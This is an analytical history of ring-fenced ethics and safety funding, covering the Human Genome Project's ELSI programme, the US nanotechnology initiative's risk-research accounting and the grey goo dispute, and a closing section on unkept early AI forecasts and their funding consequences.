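In October 1988 James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA and the new head of the NIH genome office, told a press conference that he would spend part of the budget on the ethical, legal and social implications of the research, soon known as ELSI. Eric Juengst, the first head of the NIH ELSI branch, recalls in *Self-Critical Federal Science?* (1996) that Watson announced a share of 3 to 5 per cent on his own authority, in reply to a reporter's question. The congressional subcommittee that funded NIH was as surprised as the scientists, though many people later assumed that Congress had imposed the idea. Two official studies had already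 listed the ethical problems, but nobody had proposed that the project itself should pay for work on them.

People have argued about Watson's motives ever since. Boyer and McEwen, who both helped run the programme from the 1990s, ask in *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)* whether he was worried about harm or wanted to protect the project's funding. *The Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications Program* (Hanna 1995) reports that some observers saw the money as an "unavoidable political tax". The harshest evidence is a remark that the law professor Lori Andrews attributed to Watson: "I wanted a group that would talk and talk and never get anything done."

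His conduct does not fit that remark well. Hanna reports that he wanted Jonathan Beckwith, a biologist sceptical of the project, on the advisory group, that he pressed the group to take on practical work, and that he suggested the share might reach 10 per cent by 1996. Many of the project's founders had lived through the public dispute over genetic engineering in the 1970s. Whether or not they cared about the ethics, they had good reason to prefer funding ethics early to facing a revolt later.

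Some of Watson's colleagues thought he was inviting trouble. At a 1990 briefing, a senior NIH official asked him why he wanted to subsidise "self-styled 'ethicists'". When Watson answered that the cat was already out of the bag, the official replied, "But why inflate the cat? Why put the cat on TV?"

The Department of Energy had made no similar commitment. At a Senate hearing in 1989, Al Gore, then a senator from Tennessee, told one of its officials that setting money aside would be "a signal of whether you are really taken seriously". Watson warned the department that without an ethics budget "Congress will chop your head off", and the department agreed to set aside 3 per cent.

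The NIH share began at 3 per cent and reached 5 per cent in 1991, according to *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022). In 1993, the U.S. Congress turned Watson's promise into a legal minimum of "not less than 5 percent" for the NIH genome centre (*Public Law 103-43*). The director could waive this minimum for a year by certifying to two congressional committees that too few adequate proposals on ethics had come in.

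By the end of fiscal year 1999, NIH's genome institute had spent more than $58 million on the programme and the Department of Energy $18.2 million. These sums were small for the genome project but enormous for scholars of medical ethics. Juengst notes that the programme had paid out a little over $10 million by 1993, about what one genome researcher, Eric Lander, received that year alone. Nancy Wexler, who chaired the programme's advisory group, called it the largest biomedical ethics programme in the country and probably in the world.

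The Atomic Energy Commission had the awkward task of asking for more safety research while insisting that the technology was safe. Setting aside a fixed share for ethics spares officials that task, since the ethics budget grows automatically as promises about the technology attract more money. But the scholars it funds then benefit from those promises too.

### The struggle over independence

The programme had two parts. One gave grants to outside scholars, who chose their own questions and competed for funding through peer review. The other was a working group of experts that advised both agencies, set up task forces and proposed policies. The director of the genome centre could dismiss its members at any time.

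The working group soon went well beyond genetics. Its insurance task force concluded in 1993 that the only secure protection against genetic discrimination was a health system that covered everybody, whatever their past, present or future health. The Clinton administration used this argument in its failed attempt at health reform. Some genome scientists thought the group had lost touch with their work. Juengst recalls one complaining that if the group wanted to change how Americans paid for medicine, it should "let Hillary pay for it", meaning Hillary Clinton, who led the reform effort.

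Others thought the group was too weak. A House committee reported in 1992 that the programme had no effective way to present policy recommendations to Congress, and called for a separate commission. Hanna also saw no route from academic articles to legislation, and doubted that a few consultants could speak for insurers, patients and employers who had no seats on the group.

Francis Collins, who succeeded Watson in 1993, wanted practical results. He paid for two staff members for the working group from his own laboratories' budget rather than from the ethics grants. But early in 1996 he vetoed the group's plan for an anthology on behavioural genetics, the study of how genes influence behaviour, which has a long history of misuse. Andrews, by then the group's chair, resigned in February. She accused the genome centre of interfering with the group's budget and position statements, and said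 Collins had "begun to stack" the group by adding a genome scientist as a voting member without its consent. Collins denied silencing anyone, but said the group's autonomy had "some limits" because it was not a free-standing commission.

The sociologist Troy Duster took over temporarily and asked for full autonomy. He also attacked the budget rule, arguing that the gap between what doctors could diagnose and what they could treat was a "time-bomb", so it was absurd to spend 95 per cent on mapping and sequencing and 5 per cent on the social consequences. "What about 50:50?" he asked. Watson had named a range at a press conference, and Congress later wrote its upper end, 5 per cent, into law. Nobody had based the figure on an estimate of how much work the problems required.

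On 30 April 1996 Collins and his counterpart at the Department of Energy appointed a committee to evaluate the programme. In December the committee found the working group's mandate "too broad to be satisfied by any single body". It recommended a smaller group to oversee research and a new committee on genetic policy under the Secretary of Health and Human Services. The working group's remaining members resigned, and the group no longer existed by 1997.

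Boyer and McEwen describe the evaluation as part of routine five-year planning. Dolan and colleagues set out a less innocent reading, that Collins used it to get rid of a group whose agenda differed from his, but they leave the choice to the reader. The timing, about ten weeks after Andrews resigned, favours the second reading. But Congress had been asking for a separate policy body since 1992, and the government created one in 1998, so Collins may also have had a sound reason for the change.

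The 5 per cent rule could not protect the working group, because it fixed how much the centre spent but left the director in charge of the people who spoke for the programme. Later advisory groups mostly reviewed grants and suggested priorities. In 2003 one of them described the institute as a research funding agency with "no mandate to oversee the development of policies".

### Did the money buy off the critics?

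The most serious charge against the programme is that paying ethicists gave the project legitimacy, by providing an answer to anyone who raised a concern and making potential opponents dependent on the project's success. In *Bridging the Gaps*, López (2004) reports Huijer's claim that the programme insulated the project from criticism, and uses it to ask whether similar promises about nanotechnology would turn out to be a façade. Thomas Murray, a member of the working group, worried in 1992 that the public might "let down its guard" if people overestimated what the programme could do.

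The charge is right about one large question. The programme funded studies of how to carry out genome research responsibly, but not of whether the country should spend the money on something else. George Annas and Sherman Elias, two early grantees, noticed that a 1991 workshop on research priorities gave no rating to the question of whether the project should go ahead. They did not object, because they thought no project could be trusted to fund an assessment of its own worth. To keep its independence, the Council for Responsible Genetics, a public interest group, refused to apply for grants.

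Within those limits, the money supported some sharp critics, among them Duster; Dorothy Nelkin, who analysed the metaphors scientists used to promote the project; and Stephen Hilgartner, who studied how the project's leaders set priorities, including those of the ethics programme. One geneticist called it the only federal science programme he had ever seen "that feeds the dogs that bite it". Peer review helped critics get funded because the director did not choose who received grants. But by 1996, Juengst writes, staff had to defend broad historical and philosophical studies for longer and longer after reviewers had approved them.

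A better test of independence is whether paid critics ever hindered the project, and in a few cases they did. In 1995 it emerged that most of the DNA for the first human sequence would come from one person. The scientists saw no great problem because they had removed the donor's name, but ethics scholars pointed out that someone might still identify the donor, which would also expose relatives. Staff at the two agencies wrote new consent rules and recruited more donors, which arguably slowed the work. Also in 1995, a group that included ELSI researchers recommended that scientists seek new consent, or a formal waiver, before reusing stored tissue. Many researchers protested at the cost and delay, but institutions eventually adopted the recommendations.

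Grantees therefore changed how scientists did the research, but whether to do it was not open for discussion. It is harder to tell whether the programme silenced people who would otherwise have opposed the project. Juengst suggests looking for systematic differences of opinion between scholars with and without ELSI money. That comparison would be much better evidence than the anecdotes both sides mostly rely on.

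The programme also built a research field, its least disputed achievement. Before 1990, almost no literature existed on the social effects of a new technology of this kind. ELSI scholars have since produced thousands of articles and books. Studies of screening for cystic fibrosis led to a 1997 NIH conference whose recommendations shaped medical guidelines, although Hanna had complained that the studies started too late to influence the policy debate. A set of recommendations on testing for inherited cancer risk had received more than 750 citations from other researchers by 2005.

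### How much credit for the 2008 law?

Supporters of the programme often cite the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which bars American health insurers and employers from discriminating on the basis of genetic information. Dolan and colleagues list the act among the results of ELSI research. Boyer and McEwen say more cautiously that early projects on discrimination provided a foundation for the act. Both teams have a stake in the programme, since Boyer and McEwen ran it and Dolan's team includes staff of a centre it funds.

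The grants plausibly influenced the law. Scholars with ELSI funding described how genetic discrimination could happen, and the insurance task force brought their work to the White House. The health reform bill failed, but a 1996 law on health insurance stopped insurers from treating a genetic test result alone as a pre-existing condition. The working group also asked the federal agency that enforces employment law to treat genetic discrimination as a form of disability discrimination. The agency refused at first, then largely agreed in 1995.

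But many other people were working on the same problem. Hanna listed studies by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment and by the insurance industry, and concluded that the programme was neither the first nor the only one to work on it. Representative Louise Slaughter introduced a bill against genetic discrimination in 1995, and she and her allies took 13 years to get one passed. Congress's stated reasons for the 2008 Act included past sterilisation laws and a court case over the testing of employees at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, a Department of Energy site and a centre of genome research.

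The Act also departs from the recommendation of the programme's own task force, which argued that the line between genetic and other health information was becoming indefensible and that policy should stop relying on it. The Act relies on that line, so it protects a healthy woman with a gene that raises her risk of a disease, but as written it did nothing for a woman who already had the disease. It also does not cover life or disability insurance. The programme deserves some credit for providing evidence and experts whom legislators could call on, but saying that the law came from the set-aside would overstate its role.

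The Act also provides little evidence about the ethics program's independence. Genome researchers wanted the Act too, since people who fear for their insurance may refuse to take genetic tests or volunteer for studies.

### The promises of 2000, ten years on

In June 2000 President Clinton announced the first draft of the human genome at the White House. He said it would "revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention, and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases". Collins predicted that doctors would be able to diagnose people's genetic risks within about ten years and that treatments would begin to follow about five years later.

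In 2010 Collins, by then director of NIH, conceded in *Nature* that the project's effects on clinical medicine had so far been modest. He added that people tend to overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. That is a reasonable point, but his earlier predictions had included dates. The *New York Times* reporter Nicholas Wade wrote that geneticists were almost back where they had started in the search for the causes of common diseases. He cited a study led by Nina Paynter, a Boston researcher, that followed some 19,000 women for about 12 years. A score built from 101 genetic variants did not improve predictions of who would develop heart disease, and asking about family history worked better.

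The longer-term promise has proved more accurate. In late 2023, British and American regulators approved a gene-editing treatment for sickle-cell disease. Researchers had found the treatment's target by comparing the genomes of many people.

Paynter's result was awkward for ethicists as well as promoters, because insurers, like doctors, could learn almost nothing about a woman's risk of heart disease from the 101 variants. Warnings about widespread genetic discrimination had often relied on the same forecast as the promise of cures, that genes would reveal most people's medical futures. The forecast held for rare conditions such as Huntington's disease, where one gene determines the outcome, but much less well for common ones. Clinical geneticists had complained since the 1990s that ELSI research made genes sound uniquely frightening. Some ELSI scholars replied that enthusiastic geneticists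 had done more than anyone to exaggerate the power of genes.

The set-aside continued despite the disappointment. The figures for 2000 and 2005 come from the ELSI Research Advisors' *Report to the National Advisory Council for Human Genome Research* (2005), and the others from Dolan and colleagues.

| Fiscal year | ELSI spending by the NIH genome institute |
|---|---|
| 1990 | $1.57 million |
| 2000 | $13.3 million |
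| 2005 (estimate) | $18.6 million |
| 2016 | $18.9 million |
| 2021 | $23 million |

Spending barely changed between 2005 and 2016, while consumer prices rose by about 23 per cent, so the programme lost roughly a sixth of its purchasing power. Growth had already stalled by 2005, when the advisers blamed flat federal budgets, so disappointment probably did not cause this. Between 2018 and 2021 the programme's share stayed between 5.1 and 5.4 per cent of the money the institute gives to outside researchers, which was $437 million in 2021. Measured against the institute's whole appropriation of about $616 million, the share was under 4 per cent.

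The 1993 law did not cover the Department of Energy's programme, and the department closed it after scientists had finished the sequence. This suggests that the law mattered, although the comparison is imperfect because human genetics was never the department's main business. A company can drop a voluntary promise, such as OpenAI's pledge to give safety research a share of its computing power, more easily than an agency can ignore a statute.

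Other countries adopted the idea. The Dutch government put €189 million into genomics in 2001 and earmarked 4 per cent, about €7.6 million, for ethical, social and related studies. In 2004 the Netherlands Genomics Initiative allocated 5 per cent to such studies. Norwegian programmes in biotechnology and nanotechnology have reserved between 2 and 5 per cent. The rest of NIH did not set aside a fixed share, although an expert panel recommended it in 1995 and the institute's own advisers did so again ten years later.

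The American rule is still in the federal code, as reproduced by FindLaw. Watson's old office is now called the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). The programme's advisers reviewed its past investments in September 2025, according to the NHGRI Genomics and Society Working Group's *Annual Report to Council* (2026), and in May 2026 NHGRI's *Renewal of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research* (2026) proposed a new round of grants. Because the legal minimum for ethics is a fixed share of the institute's budget, it would fall if Congress agreed to the cut the president has requested. In *Director's Update*, the institute's acting director, Hutter (2026), put the budget at $663.2 million for 2026 and the president's request for 2027 at $620 million.

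## Nanotechnology: which risks were studied and which were excluded

When the United States launched its nanotechnology programme in 2000, officials followed the genome project in funding research on social consequences, but did not reserve a fixed share of the budget for it. Nanotechnology is the control of matter at scales of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, or billionths of a metre. A sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometres thick. Materials can behave differently at the nanoscale. Copper, for instance, turns transparent.

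People worried that tiny machines might copy themselves out of control, and that the nanoparticles already in sunscreens and other products might be toxic. Some promoters of nanotechnology tried to keep the machines out of official discussion. The government did fund research on the particles, though it probably spent less than it reported.

### One vision behind the promise and the fear

The physicist Richard Feynman suggested in 1959 that people might one day arrange atoms however they liked. The engineer Eric Drexler developed the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He proposed molecular manufacturing, in which microscopic machines called assemblers would build products by fitting molecules together in chosen positions.

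A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so a single assembler placing a million atoms per second would need more than a billion years to make one gram. Drexler's solution was for assemblers to build more assemblers. After 60 doublings, one assembler would become more than a billion billion, and together they could make the gram in a fraction of a second.

Drexler's fear of "grey goo" came from the same arithmetic. An escaped assembler that could use ordinary matter as raw material would also keep doubling. He wrote that with assemblers "we will be able to remake our world or destroy it" (quoted in Bennett and Sarewitz, 2005, *Too Little, Too Late?*). He later explained in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (Drexler, 2004) that he had described the worst case because he feared the public would be too taken with the benefits to think about the dangers.

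For years the idea interested mainly novelists and enthusiasts. In 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Joy argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines differ from earlier weapons, such as bombs, because they can reproduce. Drexler had thought the danger manageable, but Joy thought it uncontrollable and proposed "relinquishment", meaning that scientists should give up some lines of research. Vinsel's term "criti-hype" fits this essay fairly well, since Joy accepted Drexler's forecast of what the technology could do and objected only to the consequences.

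Newspapers took the essay seriously because nobody could call Joy an enemy of technology. Bennett and Sarewitz counted 183 mentions of nanotechnology in popular print media in 1999, 423 in 2000 and more than 1,750 in 2003. They credit Joy with part of this rise, but the government had also just started promoting the field.

### The trillion-dollar forecast

The Clinton administration announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), which coordinates research across federal agencies, only months before Joy's essay appeared. The White House titled its announcement "Leading to the Next Industrial Revolution", and the NNI's public brochure described the goal as "unprecedented control over the material world". According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015), federal funding grew from $464 million in 2001 to a peak of $1.9 billion in 2010.

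Supporters relied heavily on a forecast that the market for nanotechnology would reach $1 trillion by about 2015. The forecast came from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds basic research and helped lead the NNI. The Congressional Record's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003) shows that Representative John Linder cited it in his opening speech when the House of Representatives debated a nanotechnology bill in May 2003. The bill's sponsor, Sherwood Boehlert, repeated the figure as something "some have estimated".

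Investors also used the forecast. Schummer, in *Societal and Ethical Implications of Nanotechnology*, found it in almost every business report on nanotechnology, sometimes attributed only to experts. The investment bank Merrill Lynch quoted it in 2004 when introducing an index of nanotechnology shares, and the venture capital firm Lux Capital boasted that it was the first to recommend following government funding. Schummer found it odd that a bank would treat a science agency as an authority on markets. The reasoning was also circular, because investors expected a boom based on government funding that politicians had provided because they expected the same boom.

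The forecast was hard to test because people disagreed about what counted as nanotechnology. Researchers in almost every science relabelled existing work as "nano". The number of scientific papers with the prefix in their titles rose from 378 in 1990 to 1,677 in 1991, and reached 23,015 in 2003. Bennett and Sarewitz attribute this partly to opportunism and partly to real advances, such as microscopes that could move single atoms. A consulting firm later estimated that products using nanotechnology earned $731 billion worldwide in 2012, which makes the forecast look reasonable. But most of these products were modest improvements on existing ones, such as faster processors and stain-resistant clothes, and fell far short of control over the material world.

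An article in The New Atlantis in early 2004 argued that politicians thought they were paying for Drexler's machines, and quoted a Texas congressman, Michael Burgess, who looked forward to "an age of self-replication". The article is openly sympathetic to Drexler, and the House debate gives its claim only limited support. Boehlert talked about sensors, lighter building materials and cancer treatments, none of which requires an assembler. Schummer's account seems closer to the truth. In it, chemists rejected Drexler's designs but borrowed a milder version of his vision to explain why their own work mattered.

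### How Congress changed the study

In April 2003 the House Science Committee held a hearing on the social effects of nanotechnology. According to the committee, Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, suggested a technical study of what nanotechnology could achieve. The committee added one to its bill, the *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2003). The section titled "Study on Molecular Manufacturing" required reviewers to identify the main scientific barriers and seek a consensus on whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. If it was, they had to estimate when it might become commercially possible and recommend a research agenda. The House passed the bill by 405 votes to 19.

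The final law, the U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), did not include the study. Congress instead ordered a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible. In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves without a machine to place them, as soap molecules do when they form a bubble, and chemists had already achieved it. *The New Atlantis* complained that the change made the study useless because everyone knew the answer.

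Drexler's supporters blamed the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group for companies that made ordinary nanotechnology products. Its president, Mark Modzelewski, ridiculed them for imagining a "devious cabal". But another Alliance official had already told a reporter that the group had approached Senator John McCain's staff to have the study removed. McCain chaired the Senate committee responsible for the bill.

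This is good evidence that the Alliance asked for the change, but it is second-hand and does not prove that the request was decisive. Bennett and Sarewitz spoke to the staff who drafted the law, and they describe a process in which small requests could easily succeed. Congress gives science bills low priority and usually passes them by unanimous consent, so one unhappy member can block them. One representative supported the bill in exchange for a clause on public discussions such as citizens' panels. Another member's worries led to a clause on "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity", an unusual subject for a federal law in 2003.

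The Alliance had an obvious commercial motive. Its members sold products like coatings and powders, and a finding that assemblers were feasible would have encouraged customers to associate those products with grey goo. Modzelewski wanted to distance himself from Drexler's ideas, and told one of Drexler's allies in an email that the ideas were "comic relief".

The final law still covered part of the extreme risk. The House bill had also included a study of "safe nanotechnology", covering self-replicating machines and their release into the environment, to be finished within six years. Congress renamed this a study of "responsible development", kept both subjects, and moved the deadline up to the programme's first review, due in June 2005. The law therefore required a study of what rules self-replicating machines might need, but not of whether anyone could build them.

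The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, took on both studies, according to its *Statement of Task*. Its 2006 report discussed Drexler's kind of manufacturing and concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such systems could do. The rewording made an official assessment less likely and probably less thorough, but did not prevent it.

### Smalley against Drexler

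Drexler's best-known scientific opponent was Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering buckyballs, ball-shaped molecules of carbon. In a 2001 magazine article, Smalley argued that an assembler would need "fingers" to control atoms, and that such fingers were impossible for two reasons. A chemical reaction involves many atoms close together, and fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit around them all. The fingers would also be too sticky, because the atoms they picked up would bond to them and not come off.

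Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers of this kind. He said an assembler would hold reactive molecules in the right position and let ordinary chemistry join them. He cited the ribosome, which builds proteins in living cells from genetic instructions, as proof that molecular machines can make complicated things precisely.

*Chemical and Engineering News* published an exchange between Smalley and Drexler on 1 December 2003, two days before President Bush signed the new law. Smalley accepted that enzymes and ribosomes can do precise chemistry, but noted that they work in water and make only a limited range of materials. He asked what chemistry would let a machine build everything else. Drexler answered that his designs resembled factories more than cells and would guide reactions by positioning molecules mechanically. Smalley thought that pushing molecules together would rarely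 produce the intended reaction, but neither man had an experiment that could settle the question.

Smalley ended by accusing Drexler of creating a "monster" that had "scared our children". He was objecting to public discussion of assemblers rather than disputing whether they could work, which suggests that he was also concerned about the field's reputation.

Bennett and Sarewitz suspect that many scientists had a similar motive, though they admit that they are speculating. If machines could reproduce uncontrollably, there would be a strong case for abandoning some research, as Joy proposed. In their view, scientists found that unthinkable, so "self-replication must be deemed impossible". Even if Bennett and Sarewitz are right about the motive, scientists may also have had good reasons for thinking that uncontrolled self-replication was impossible.

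People who propose a machine unlike any that exists need to show that it can work, so The New Atlantis got the burden of proof backwards when it claimed that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler. But a feasibility study was one way to ask them to show it.

### Was it sound to leave grey goo out?

The best defence of excluding grey goo is that it was physically implausible, so studying it would have wasted money and frightened people for no reason. The chemist George Whitesides wrote in 2001 that assemblers were not a workable strategy and that "we have nothing to fear from gray goo" for the foreseeable future. He thought any robust self-replicating system would probably be a chemical one as complex as a primitive bacterium, but he said such a system would deserve careful assessment.

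More than twenty years later, nobody has built an assembler of the kind Drexler described, which favours the sceptics. Given what scientists knew in 2003, it was reasonable not to fund a large research programme on runaway machines when people were already handling nanoparticles at work and putting them on their skin.

Drexler himself soon played down the original warning. In the 2004 paper "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines. A factory the size of a desktop printer, with tiny working parts fixed inside it, would be simpler and more efficient, so nobody would have a reason to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator would require. In his summary of the paper, Drexler called grey goo "an obsolete distraction".

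However, he wrote that physical law does not forbid runaway replication, and complained that attempts to separate other research from grey goo had led to "false scientific denials" of his ideas. He now worried mainly about what people competing with one another might deliberately do with powerful manufacturing technology, including making weapons.

The 2004 paper therefore supports ignoring the risk of an accident with self-copying machines, but it does not justify deleting the study. The House had asked whether molecular manufacturing could work at all, and Drexler's remaining fears depended on the answer. The law authorised about $3.7 billion over four years, and an expert review would have cost a tiny fraction of that. If the sceptics were right, a thorough review would have helped their case more than name-calling did. Critics have since dismissed warnings of human extinction from AI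 as science fiction too, but the weakness of Drexler's case is not evidence against those warnings.

### The toxicity of small particles

Studying the less dramatic risk was easier to defend in Congress. Representative Ralph Hall told the House in 2003 that some worries about nanotechnology seemed to belong to science fiction, but that there were "very real issues" with the effects of tiny particles on health and the environment. He said that public distrust had hurt nuclear power and genetically modified foods, and that scientists could not simply tell people, "Trust us, it is safe." Hall saw safety research partly as a way to protect the technology's prospects, and this argument helped get the research into the law.

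Nanoparticles are unusual because their effects depend on size and shape as well as chemical composition. Andrew Maynard, a scientist who had coordinated federal research on the subject, compared a kitchen knife with a frying pan in his congressional testimony, *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008* (Maynard, 2008). Both are mostly iron, but they cause harm in different ways. Nanoscale titanium dioxide looks like any other white powder, so a regulator who considers only its chemistry may miss what makes it dangerous. By then, experiments had shown that some nanoparticles could enter cells or travel along nerves, but nobody knew how often this would make people ill.

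The NNI was poorly designed for directing money towards such questions. It had no budget of its own and could not tell agencies what to study. Its published total was the sum of what each agency had decided to spend. The 2003 law required attention to "ethical, legal, environmental, and other appropriate societal concerns" but set no minimum share of funding for them. It authorised less than $25 million over four years for the Environmental Protection Agency, about 0.7 per cent of all the funding it authorised.

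Social research received even less funding at first. Bennett and Sarewitz estimate that the NSF spent about $10 million on it in the programme's first four years, less than 0.4 per cent of the $2.7 billion the government spent on nanotechnology.

### How much "safety" research was about safety?

The NNI reported spending on environmental, health and safety (EHS) research separately in its accounts. For 2006 the figure was $37.7 million, about 3 per cent of federal nanotechnology research funding. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the projects included in this figure. GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2008) found that 22 of the 119 projects were not mainly about the risks of nanotechnology. These 22 projects had received about $7 million, and many of them explored how nanotechnology could clean up pollution or detect hazardous substances.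 This work is useful, but it does not show whether the nanomaterials themselves are harmful.

Agencies had to put each project into one of a few categories, and officials said they had chosen EHS because no other category fitted better. Agencies also had no guidance on how to divide a project with several purposes. The auditors did not accuse anyone of fraud. Some errors left out relevant research. NIH, for example, funded drug-delivery research that also showed how nanoparticles behave in the body, but did not count it as safety research because safety was not its main purpose.

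The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a group at the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars in Washington, used a stricter test. Maynard was its chief science adviser. In 2008 the NNI published a research strategy that listed 246 projects and cited $68 million of risk research in 2006. Maynard's group graded each project by its relevance to risk and rated only 62 highly relevant, worth about $13 million. It then searched more widely and found relevant projects that the NNI had missed. The table combines these counts with those of the GAO and uses $1.3 billion as the total for 2006.

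| What was counted as safety research in 2006 | Amount | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| All projects in the NNI's strategy | $68 million | 5.2% |
| The NNI's EHS budget line | $37.7 million | 2.9% |
| The same line without the projects GAO rejected | about $31 million | 2.4% |
| Maynard's wider search, highly or substantially relevant | $37.8 million | 2.9% |
| Maynard's wider search, highly relevant only | $20.4 million | 1.6% |
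| The NNI's strategy, highly relevant only | $12.8 million | 1.0% |

The highest figure is about five times the lowest, for the same government in the same year. Maynard's often-quoted 1 per cent is too low an estimate of all the risk research under way, since his wider search found more. The $68 million is much harder to defend. Maynard thought the NNI was right to list all 246 projects, because each had some bearing on safety, but that adding up their budgets without saying how relevant each one was was misleading.

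A low safety share may also partly reflect relabelling that inflates the nanotechnology total. If a chemistry department renames an old project "nano", the total rises and the safety share falls, although nobody has spent any more money. Schummer describes governments relabelling whole research budgets this way to look competitive.

Maynard asked Congress to reserve at least 10 per cent of the federal nanotechnology budget for environmental, health and safety research, including $50 million a year for urgent questions from regulators and industry. A 2008 bill included the 10 per cent minimum, but Congress did not enact it, and later attempts to renew the 2003 law also failed, so agencies remained free to set their own safety budgets.

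The accounting problems continued. In a second audit, *Nanotechnology* (2012), GAO could not tell whether 18 per cent of the EHS projects it reviewed for 2010 were mainly about risk. It again blamed a lack of detailed guidance, which it had asked the government to provide four years earlier.

### The safety share from 2005 to 2026

The National Nanotechnology Initiative's own figures, though open to doubt, show that environmental, health and safety spending rose from $35 million in 2005 to about $100 million a year in 2014–2016, then fell. The latest figures are in the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026).

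| Fiscal year | Category | Safety spending | All NNI spending | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | EHS research | $35 million | about $1.2 billion | 2.9% |
| 2010 | EHS research | about $90 million | about $1.9 billion | about 5% |
| 2015 | EHS research | about $100 million | about $1.5 billion | about 7% |
| 2024 | Responsible development | $53.9 million | $2,248.3 million | 2.4% |
| 2025 (estimate) | Responsible development | $49.1 million | $2,122.4 million | 2.3% |
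| 2026 (president's request) | Responsible development | $15.5 million | $1,449.1 million | 1.1% |

The category changed between 2015 and 2024, so the table is not one continuous series. "Responsible development" includes EHS research but can also cover other work, and agencies may have moved some projects elsewhere. The totals also include different work. NASA, for example, now counts nanotechnology work from its science division that it did not report before. Definitions can make a big difference even within one year. When the NNI included safety work from other parts of the programme, it estimated that EHS activities made up nearly 10 per cent of its 2017 request.

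If the broad pattern is real, it does not fit the idea that safety funding simply follows promises about the technology. Between 2010 and 2015, total funding fell by about a fifth, but reported safety spending rose slightly. By 2024, total funding had reached a new high, but the safety line was about half of what EHS research had received in 2015. Interest may have faded, or researchers may have answered some of the early questions about common materials. The budget figures are consistent with either explanation.

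The proposed fall in 2026 has a partly different cause. The president asked for large cuts to research in general, and the request for all nanotechnology was 36 per cent below 2024 spending. The request for safety research was 71 per cent below. If safety research had kept its 2024 share of the total, the request for it would have been about $34.7 million. The general cut therefore accounts for about half of the $38.4 million reduction, and safety's smaller share of the total accounts for the other half.

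The budget requests for each agency help separate cuts to safety research from cuts to nanotechnology as a whole. At the NSF, safety research would lose 76 per cent of its funding and nanotechnology as a whole 71 per cent, so nearly all of the safety loss comes from the general cut. The Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, would spend $20 million more on nanotechnology than in 2024 but end its $1.1 million safety programme. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which studies how nanoparticles affect the workers who handle them, would have its funding for this work cut from $10.5 million to zero. Congress decides what agencies receive, but no law guarantees safety research a minimum share.

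## Artificial intelligence's failed promises and its early warnings

Researchers in artificial intelligence have a longer record of unkept promises than those in nanotechnology. They promised thinking machines in the 1950s and 1960s and automated experts in the 1980s, and both times they lost credibility when the machines fell short. Over the same decades a few mathematicians warned that intelligent machines might escape human control, but almost nobody funded work on the problem. The broken promises may have made the warnings harder to believe, or the machines may have been too weak to worry anyone.

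### Thinking machines within a generation

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, gave a talk based on his work with Allen Newell. They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music of real aesthetic value. The mathematician Richard Bellman complained that this was not scientific writing. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) reports that Simon and Newell replied that responsible scientists ought to alert the country's leaders to developments "only a decade off". They were defending a promise as a warning. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years after their deadline.

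Marvin Minsky, who helped found the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

Some famous promises were milder than people remember. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) revisits the original sources. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in face-to-face services and in jobs on rough ground. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied saying it, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 per cent expected human-level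 machines within 20 years, and 42 per cent thought they would take more than 50.

Garvey argues that Simon and Newell's promises persuaded the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) to fund AI. The promises probably helped, but the agency also had military reasons to want better computers. Its computing office opened in 1962 and turned a few small projects into a large field, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). At MIT, one project spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives.

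### ALPAC, Lighthill and the disputed first winter

Machine translation researchers were the first to lose their funding over a failed promise. In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), a scientific panel sponsored by the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA, reported that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none would do so soon. The American government then cancelled its funding for translation projects.

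In Britain, the Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess AI, and his 1973 report was scathing, especially about robots. The government ended support for AI research in all but two universities. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM) that the council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from one controversial laboratory in Edinburgh.

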